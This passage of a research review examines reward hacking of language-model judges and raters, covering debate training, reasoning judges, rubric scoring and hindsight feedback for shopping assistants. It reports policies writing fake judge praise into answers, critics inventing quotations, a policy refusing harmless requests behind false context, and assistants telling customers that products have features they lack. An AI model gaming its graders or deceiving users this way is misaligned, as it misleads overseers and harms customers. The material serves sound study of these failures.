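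The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) equals J · √[p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))], where J is the factor by which random grader errors shrink the reward signal, p is the share of answers that are right and q is the share that the judge accepts. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the MCC during training.

### Peak accuracy and what followed

| Grader | Training runs | Peak validation accuracy | Later in training |
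|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 1 | 0.773 | Roughly level |
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.726 | Accuracy falls, reward rises |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 0.747 | Roughly level |

The checker's peak serves as an approximate ceiling for the other two graders. The critic recovered this share of the gap between the judge alone and the checker:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

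The two judge-based peaks differ by only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues emphasize what happened after the peak more than this difference. Locating the peak requires reference answers, and on a task without them, nobody could tell from the rising reward when to stop training.

With the judge alone, the policy adopted authoritative language, took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It also filled its solutions with commentary written as if by the judge or by Bob, the critic, although these runs had no critic. About 90% of answers contained this commentary by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

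One of the problems concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question asks how many orders are possible for the afternoon's typing. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that could remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the subsets gives 704. The policy followed its solution with imagined reactions, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win." The judge repeated the faulty steps and accepted the answer.

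During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the solutions must have caused this.

Rising approval with falling correctness fits the definition of persuasive misleading, with a language model as the evaluator. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether such an effect carries over to people, as Wen and colleagues had. People might well be suspicious of a solution that contains its own favourable verdict. The study also didn't record the policy's stated confidence, so the authoritative tone is not a measure of overconfidence.

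### What the critic did

With a critic, the solver didn't develop the same hacking behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through solutions step by step, and its MCC stayed stable for much longer.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even though the default prompt included instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Training with a second prompt, which included instructions to argue against every solution, led to the same behaviour. Because the critic's reward was 1 − r, it received no reward for honestly agreeing with a solution that the judge accepted, and this evidently influenced its behaviour more than the wording of the prompt did.

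Many critiques identified real gaps. In one minimisation problem, the solver gave a minimum value that no three positive numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solution. Other critiques made minor objections to ambiguous wording, which occasionally won the critic a few votes but seldom a majority.

### Judges that have the reference answer

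The judge's decline could have occurred because it was a language model or because it lacked the reference answer. Huang and colleagues changed the grader while keeping the reference answer available. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with either a rule-based verifier or a hybrid, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked answers that the rules rejected. With the hybrid, the best checkpoint averaged 57.3 on the mathematics benchmarks, 2.3 points more than with the rules alone. On general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid's advantage grew to 3.6 points.

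*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares models trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and reports that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

A language model that has a reference answer to compare against can therefore grade better than a set of rules, but a policy can still learn to exploit it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small model for verification, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the answers that the rules had rejected. The policy then learned to exploit the fine-tuned model, and most of the hybrid's advantage disappeared. A verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning showed no such hacking in training. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is thus a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation when a policy trains against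 it.

### Weaker judges and other variations

To make the judge depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues disabled its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They compared the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and a longer debate in which the solver replies to the critique. The judge's MCC held up best in the longer debate and worst with the judge alone, and validation accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the standard judge with a critic but no reply. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding the reply had made no difference.

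The arguments got worse. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's replies used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Debate can therefore produce better solutions while also training a model to argue dishonestly. Discarding everything after the first solution removes the arguments from the final output, but the solver and critic share the same weights, and the study did not test whether the model also argues dishonestly in other settings.

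Another variation replaced the votes with pairwise preferences. The judge compared two solutions, and the one it preferred received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one would make the judge harder to fool. Instead, in a preliminary experiment with about the same number of judgments, the policy hacked this grader faster than it hacked the judge alone.

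A likely reason is that many pairs don't differ in correctness. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the two solutions are independent, both are right or both are wrong in 82% of pairs. The judge must still pick a winner, so other features of the solutions determine the reward. Asking the solver for short numbered steps didn't help either, as accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with the judge alone.

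The researchers also tested whether the reward could overcome a prompt that told the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. The solver complied at first, and one of its visible solutions included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then raised accuracy to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, both with and without a critic. After the peak, the critic again helped keep the judge accurate.

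With the weakened judge alone, the solver learned to disregard its misleading prompt over about the first 20% of training, then began to hack the judge. Even when both the solver and the critic had misleading prompts, peak accuracy was roughly the same as in ordinary debate, although the judge performed worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the solver could earn reward more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. They call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a tendency that earlier training has put into the weights.

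### Reward on unseen problems

Reward was higher on training problems than on validation problems, and this gap was much larger with the checker than with the judge. Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 20% of the training problems. With the checker, training reward rose faster but validation reward ended lower, a clear sign of overfitting. With the judge alone, the gap widened only slightly.

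A smaller gap between training and validation reward usually means that a model has learned something general, but here the general skill may have been persuasion. The researchers explain that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A passage of praise in the judge's voice can work on any problem, but a trick for counting piles of letters can't. Validation reward therefore doesn't protect against reward hacking, because it will rise with training reward if the same exploit works on both sets. By the same reasoning, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could affect a model's behaviour on many others, though the study did not test this directly.

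### Other differences between the runs

Some of the apparent resistance to hacking under debate could be due to slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs with the judge alone, to keep the training of two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. As a crude estimate, if the solver's change per step is proportional to the learning rate and to its share of the batch, it changed an eighth as much per step. A complete debate run would then correspond to the first 12.5% of a run with the judge alone, before the impersonation had become nearly universal.

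Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Accuracy peaked higher with the critic than with the judge alone, and it levelled off about 40% of the way through the run. When the researchers paired solvers and critics from nearby checkpoints, neither role was clearly still improving after that point. But a lower learning rate can raise the peak by itself. A run with the judge alone, at the lower learning rate and half the batch size, would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report one.

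In debate, the policy also spends half of its training finding faults in solutions, which might make it better at solving problems regardless of how the judge votes. In preliminary experiments with a frozen critic, results were similar to or worse than those with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. But the same result would appear if the solver improved by practising criticism, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

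The 45% estimate is also imprecise. If the estimates of the three peaks are independent, its standard error is about 15 percentage points. The lower ends of the 95% intervals for the peaks are 0.759, 0.717 and 0.737, in table order. The paper gives a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak of the two judge-based methods, but warns that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. With four answers per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between them, for example, the probability would be about 0.97. The answer-checker figure comes from a single run, and the four debate runs differed in word limit or prompt.

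### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every solution, right and wrong ones earn almost the same reward, so the solver learns little.

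A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. That experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the solver and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The critic learned to make spurious objections in harsh language, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

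This is possible because only the gap between rewards matters, and harsh criticism that lowers every score equally leaves that gap unchanged. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to their harder problems and more capable models. Their runs without word limits suggest that the limits also contributed substantially.

The critic also had difficulty helping the judge in another of their experiments, where they froze the solver and trained the critic with reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task, but its reward rose slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. A policy can thus recognise an error without being able to convince a noisy or stubborn judge.

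### When a critique gives the judge better information

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined the judge's verdicts without training any model on them. They used five pairings of a weaker judge with a stronger model that wrote both the solutions and the critiques. Their critic chose whether to agree or disagree with each solution, and no training reward influenced that choice. Kenton and colleagues' critic, by contrast, was pushed towards objecting by its reward of 1 − r. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the solver defends its own solution and there is no critic.

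A critic improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings, mainly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions. The false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the false negative rate stayed about the same. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, by contrast, evidence of independent checking dropped from 67–82% of correct verdicts under consultancy to 16–31% with a critic. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone.

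The benefit on mathematics is smaller if the baseline is a judge that reads only the solution, as in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report these figures as macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions:

| Solver and critic / judge | Solution only | Solution defended by solver | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
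|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Only the first pairing did better with a critique than with the solution alone. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy on mathematics came from one-sided advocacy making the judge worse.

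Julian Michael, a researcher on debate, objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, even if they are random. In response, Elasky and colleagues recalculated with Youden's J, the same J as above, which is zero for random verdicts. They found that debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant in all five successful pairings in the extended study. They also found that judges tended to accept critics' mistakes. In one pairing, the judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong, although the problems that critics get wrong are probably harder.

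In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, replies to the critique did not improve the verdicts, whereas a reply helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs. The two results are consistent because Elasky and colleagues judged debates between models that had never trained against the judge, so the critics had not yet learned to make the fabricated and false claims that a reply could help expose.

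## General instructions scored by different LLM judges

Kenton and colleagues could check their weak judge against an answer key. Requests for advice or a short essay have no answer key, so Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used a stronger judge to measure quality. They trained the same policies on the same general instructions with a series of smaller judges, then had the stronger judge score the results. Training with judges that scored without reasoning first led to ordinary reward hacking. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first got very high scores from the stronger judge, but at least one did so by deceiving it.

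### One gold judge and its imitators

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose reasoning can be inspected. It scored answers from 0 to 9, mainly for how closely they followed the instruction, then for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The instructions came from Tulu 3, a public collection for training general assistants. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 scored answers to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

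Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned, through distillation, to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s is the gold score and ŝ is the judge's own, so an error of three points still received a reward of 0.89. This second stage eliminated most malformed outputs.

The judges then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 other Tulu 3 instructions. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 further instructions.

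The reward was the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives one answer a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, the reward is 7.3. An answer with a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gets 7.4. If the reward were the most likely score instead, both answers would get a 7.

### Results by size and type of judge

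Most policies eventually scored close to the maximum from the judge used to train them. But with non-reasoning judges of every size, the gold score rose and then fell. It generally peaked higher and fell later with larger judges, much as it did with larger proxies for Gao and colleagues, but it fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Adding a KL penalty to training with that judge, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, did not prevent the fall.

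With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score peaked higher than with its non-reasoning counterpart but then declined. An untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring produced only a small improvement, so reasoning alone was not enough.

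The judges' agreement with the gold judge did not predict this. Liu and colleagues had measured agreement on 738 fixed examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, which led to severe reward hacking, scored 87.8, higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9.

One reason is that the fixed answers came from models that had never trained against these judges. Suppose a judge gives top marks to one kind of worthless answer, which makes up one in 10,000 test answers. The error barely affects the judge's agreement score, but a policy trained against the judge can learn to give that kind of answer to every prompt.

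### High scores from deceptive answers

In all 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused a harmless request and surrounded the refusal with false context that made it look correct. For example, when asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy did not write one, but the gold judge gave its answer a 9.

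The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers reworded these instructions several times, even describing this particular strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, just above the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored 39.1% on the harder prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

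A second Llama policy was trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. Each answer's reward was the share of other answers in its group that the judge ranked below it. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, partly by misleading GPT-4.1 about what the user had asked for.

These results expose a weakness in the proxy-and-gold design. The error in a training reward has two parts:

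training reward − true quality = (training reward − gold score) + (gold score − true quality)

Comparing the training judge with the gold judge measures only the first part. That part grew with the non-reasoning judges, so the graph showed familiar reward hacking. With the reasoning judges, it stayed small while the second part grew, so the graph appeared to show success. A stronger judge can therefore safely stand in for truth only on the kinds of answers it evaluates reliably, and training can move a policy away from those kinds.

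Adding another judge doesn't necessarily help, since the same policy also misled GPT-4.1, which had a different task and different instructions. Both judges are OpenAI models, and the Arena-Hard results come from GPT-4.1 alone, so a judge from another developer might not have been misled. People would presumably have noticed that the essay was missing, but Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of quality, so it is unclear how much of the slow early rise in gold score was real improvement.

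### Distillation, rubrics and reasoning effort

Reasoning judges did more computation before scoring than non-reasoning ones, and they had also learned from the gold judge's reasoning. To separate these two advantages, Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without distillation from the gold judge. Policies trained with these judges hacked the reward in much the same way as policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

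They also tried to give a non-reasoning judge some of the gold judge's thinking in the form of a rubric, a list of points to check, which the gold judge wrote for every instruction. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9 and that of a fine-tuned one from 87.8 to 89.7, but the hacking remained.

The third comparison varied how long the gold judge reasoned, and new judges learned to imitate that reasoning. It used only examples where the shorter reasoning led to the same score as the longest, so the new judges differed mainly in the length of the reasoning they learned.

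| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of training policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
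| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| 4B, distilled from the longest reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to hacking. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the non-distilled 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally but had opposite effects.

The ablations show what raises a policy's score from the gold judge, which is not the same as what improves the policy. A training judge distilled from the gold judge's reasoning may also have learned its mistakes. The gold score drops when an answer exploits a flaw unique to the training judge, but it stays high when both judges share the flaw. Distillation could therefore have trained the policy to exploit the gold judge's weaknesses.

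### Why test accuracy can mislead

Judges with similar benchmark accuracy can also produce different training results when the final tests include problems with checkable answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Each judge then provided the reward for training the same Qwen3-8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved across a range of general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

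On one benchmark, 59% of the correct verdicts from the judge RRM-32B rested on unsound reasons, against 40% for the other judge, Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might rightly prefer a comforting reply to a cold one, but only because the comforting reply uses bullet points. That verdict counts as correct when the judge is tested on fixed pairs of replies, but in training the policy can add bullet points without making its replies more comforting.

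Across Lai and colleagues' judges, ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations come from a small set of judges, and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, both prepared the reference reasons and checked the judges against them. Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give sound reasons. The policy trained with their 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7 on the tests, compared with 59.4 when the judge had been rewarded only for correct verdicts.

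Accurate judges can also give a policy too little to learn from. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the policy, prompts and training settings fixed and changed only the judge. Four of the judges were probes that read the internal activations of Qwen3 models of different sizes. GPT-4o provided the labels for testing the probes and scored the final policies.

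| Size of model behind the probe | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The smallest probe was the least accurate and trained a weaker policy than the next size up, but from 1.7 billion parameters upward, larger probes trained weaker policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more rewards near the end of the scale, so answers to the same prompt differed less in reward and GRPO had a weaker training signal.

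Accuracy still matters to some extent, however. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired two small policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with untuned judges that did not have the reference answers. Across 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judges of similar size differed greatly. By Wang's measure, training turned 37% of initially correct rejections into acceptances for a Qwen judge and 85% for an OLMo judge, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

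Wang also replaced the LLM judges with a grader that checked answers. Training with this grader raised the accuracy of the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, whereas none of the judges produced a detectable gain. For the smaller policy, even this grader made no detectable difference.

These findings are consistent if the importance of accuracy depends on how much the judges differ. Wang's judges ranged from poor to fairly good and were tested on the policies' own starting answers. Liu and colleagues compared judges that had all learned from the same gold judge and mostly scored within a few points of one another. Large differences in accuracy can predict how well a judge holds up in training, but small ones may matter less than which mistakes the judges still make. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several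 samples, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the reward model and policy come from the same model family.

### Errors of the judge and gaps in the rubric

A scoring scheme can reward the wrong thing even when the judge applies it without error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from errors in applying the scheme. Each medical or science question came with a rubric of weighted criteria, such as listing three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

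The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same prompts and rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to the trained policies' answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

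| Training judge | Rejected share, medical | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the new credit the policy was receiving by the end of training was therefore false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on the medical questions. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, read claims into answers that never made them, or accepted answers that only addressed the right general topic.

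Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b improved until step 350, and its score then stayed nearly level.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy improved. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, even when the training reward was still climbing.

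To check for gaps in the rubrics, a panel of three models judged the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b on medical questions against its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

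The rubrics had encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims increased. With the stronger judge, overall quality still fell on both subjects, but by less.

The instructions for the comparison without rubrics favoured the starting model, though, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once for each setting, and they describe the link with the rubrics' weights as a correlation. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, compared with 1.02 points on Mahmoud and colleagues' own questions.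 That is consistent with their explanation, but changing the weights and training again would be a better test.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes having the judge score answers on a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that following a fixed template brings less reward. The method doesn't add penalties that the full rubric lacks.

### Predicting which errors a policy will find

A policy can only exploit an error if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that developers can make before training. For each kind of empty answer that a judge might accept, they calculated its exposure:

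exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces it × the judge's false positive rate on it

Each training step in these runs had 256 answers. As a made-up example, if the policy produces one kind of bad answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about 6.1 such answers earn reward per step. If the policy produces another kind only 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, about 1.2 earn reward per step. The policy may therefore exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer of the second kind.

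Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of empty answer on mathematics problems, using seven judges that had the reference answers. Without intervention, their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. They therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce each kind at one of three rates, and rotated the rates to keep them independent of the judges' errors.

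The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six. Exposure separated exploited from unexploited kinds with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false positive rate alone and 0.847 for the policy's tendency alone. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUROC of only 0.379, which is worse than guessing, because the policy tended to exploit the more accurate judges. For example, on hard problems, it exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate model that verifier came from in only one.

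A judge's false positives before training thus only partly predict what happens during training. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of answers that exposure ranked differently from one of its two components, and recorded their predictions in advance. Exposure correctly predicted which answer would take hold first in all six runs. It did not predict what happened later, since an answer that the judge accepted more often could still displace the first.

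Exploitation also depended on the prompts. After this fine-tuning, it occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. GRPO reinforces an accepted empty answer more strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer in its group to earn reward, than on an easy one, where most of the group earns reward anyway. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. The same judge can therefore be safe on one set of prompts and exploitable on another. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

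The method requires someone to list the possible exploits first. It has worked for one small policy with short, known patterns that the researchers had deliberately made more common. The Llama policy's deceptive strategy took hundreds of steps to develop, and an audit of the starting model might never have sampled it.

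## Shopping advice rated before or after the outcome

The value of advice depends on what happens to the person who follows it, so even a careful judge may not be able to score it from the text alone. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept the advice tasks, the assistant and the simulated customer the same, and changed when the customer gave feedback. When feedback came at the end of the conversation, assistants learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. When it came after a simulated outcome of the customer's choice, assistants became much more truthful. The paper calls the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

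### The shop and its simulated customer

In the main task, a customer at an online shop needs a product with a particular feature, and the assistant advises on three options. The assistant's prompt lists eight attributes of each product, some marked as unspecified, while the customer sees at most the prices. Two other tasks cover restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

The policies were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied 11,000 preference pairs for each task. For each pair, it read its conversations with two shops that sold the same products, then chose the service it found more satisfactory. With immediate feedback, it chose right after the conversations. With partial hindsight, it first decided what to buy and learned whether the purchase had the required feature. With full hindsight, it learned the features of all three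 products.

Liang and colleagues calculated the gold reward, a measure of true utility, from the customer's needs and purchase. The reward is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. If the purchase has the feature, the reward is 1, unless the customer also wants a low price. In that case, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

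Customers also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between −1 and 1. The instructions reserved the lowest score for bad service, such as misleading or incorrect information. But customers did not have the product table, so they had no way to recognise false claims.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Anyone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out. The foresight value of a conversation is this prediction, and the hindsight value is what the resulting choice is actually worth. For a single purchase, the two are:

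foresight value = Σ b(x | m) · U(a, x)

hindsight value = U(a, x*)

Here m is the conversation, a is the customer's choice after it, and U is the utility. The sum is over every possible set of product features x. The customer assigns each set the probability b(x | m), and x* is the set the products actually have.

The assistant's words affect both values through the choice a. They also affect foresight value through the belief b, so an assistant can raise that value just by making the products sound better. This second effect disappears once the customer knows the outcome.

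In one test, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The three on offer cost $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816, and all had only 4K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the two cheapest had 8K, and the customer chose the one at $1,021. The assistant trained with partial hindsight explained that none had 8K, and the customer bought nothing.

Suppose the customer believes the false claim with 90% probability. The foresight value of the false answer is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, compared with 0 for the honest answer. The hindsight values are −1 for the false answer and 0 for the honest one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the customer would prefer the false answer 69% of the time before the outcome and 27% of the time after it. With these utilities, a false claim raises the foresight value whenever the customer thinks it is more likely true than not.

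Many choices have consequences that take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues consider a rater who watches for N steps after the conversation, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The rater's estimate of the difference in value between two policies is then off by at most γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 3.1 after ten steps to 0.38 after thirty.

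### Satisfaction and utility after training

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell, much as the proxy and gold scores separated in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, the average rating reached 0.97 (about 4.9 on the original five-point scale), but utility was −0.71, lower than the 0 an assistant would have scored by selling nothing. Since only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed.

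With partial hindsight, ratings stayed high and utility rose to +0.18. With full hindsight, satisfaction and utility also rose together.

The researchers repeated the comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy to favour the preferred answer in each stored pair, without a separate reward model. Immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, but the gap between the two was significantly larger with PPO. This is probably because PPO keeps generating new answers during training and can find ones that the reward model overrates, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. Partial hindsight narrowed the gap with both methods.

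One of the failures Liang and colleagues describe shows a weakness of partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Two models definitely had such racks, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The true utility was only 770/950 = 0.81, but the dishwasher had the required feature, so the outcome alone didn't reveal the cheaper alternative. Full hindsight would have revealed that the assistant had left it out.

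### Shoppers who were real people

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained by DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

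| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistant trained on immediate feedback made false claims in eight of the ten scenarios, and the other assistant made none. Ten is a small sample, and the assistants' replies were written in advance, so people in the same scenario could see the same false claim. The paper's p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, were calculated as if the participants were independent, so they probably overstate how far the result would carry over to new products.

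Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, with a difference of 0.05 points and a standard error of about 0.14. People's immediate ratings were therefore no use for identifying the misleading assistant, but they didn't clearly favour it either. The study shows that an assistant trained to please a simulated customer can harm real ones, but not that training on real people's immediate ratings would produce the same assistant.

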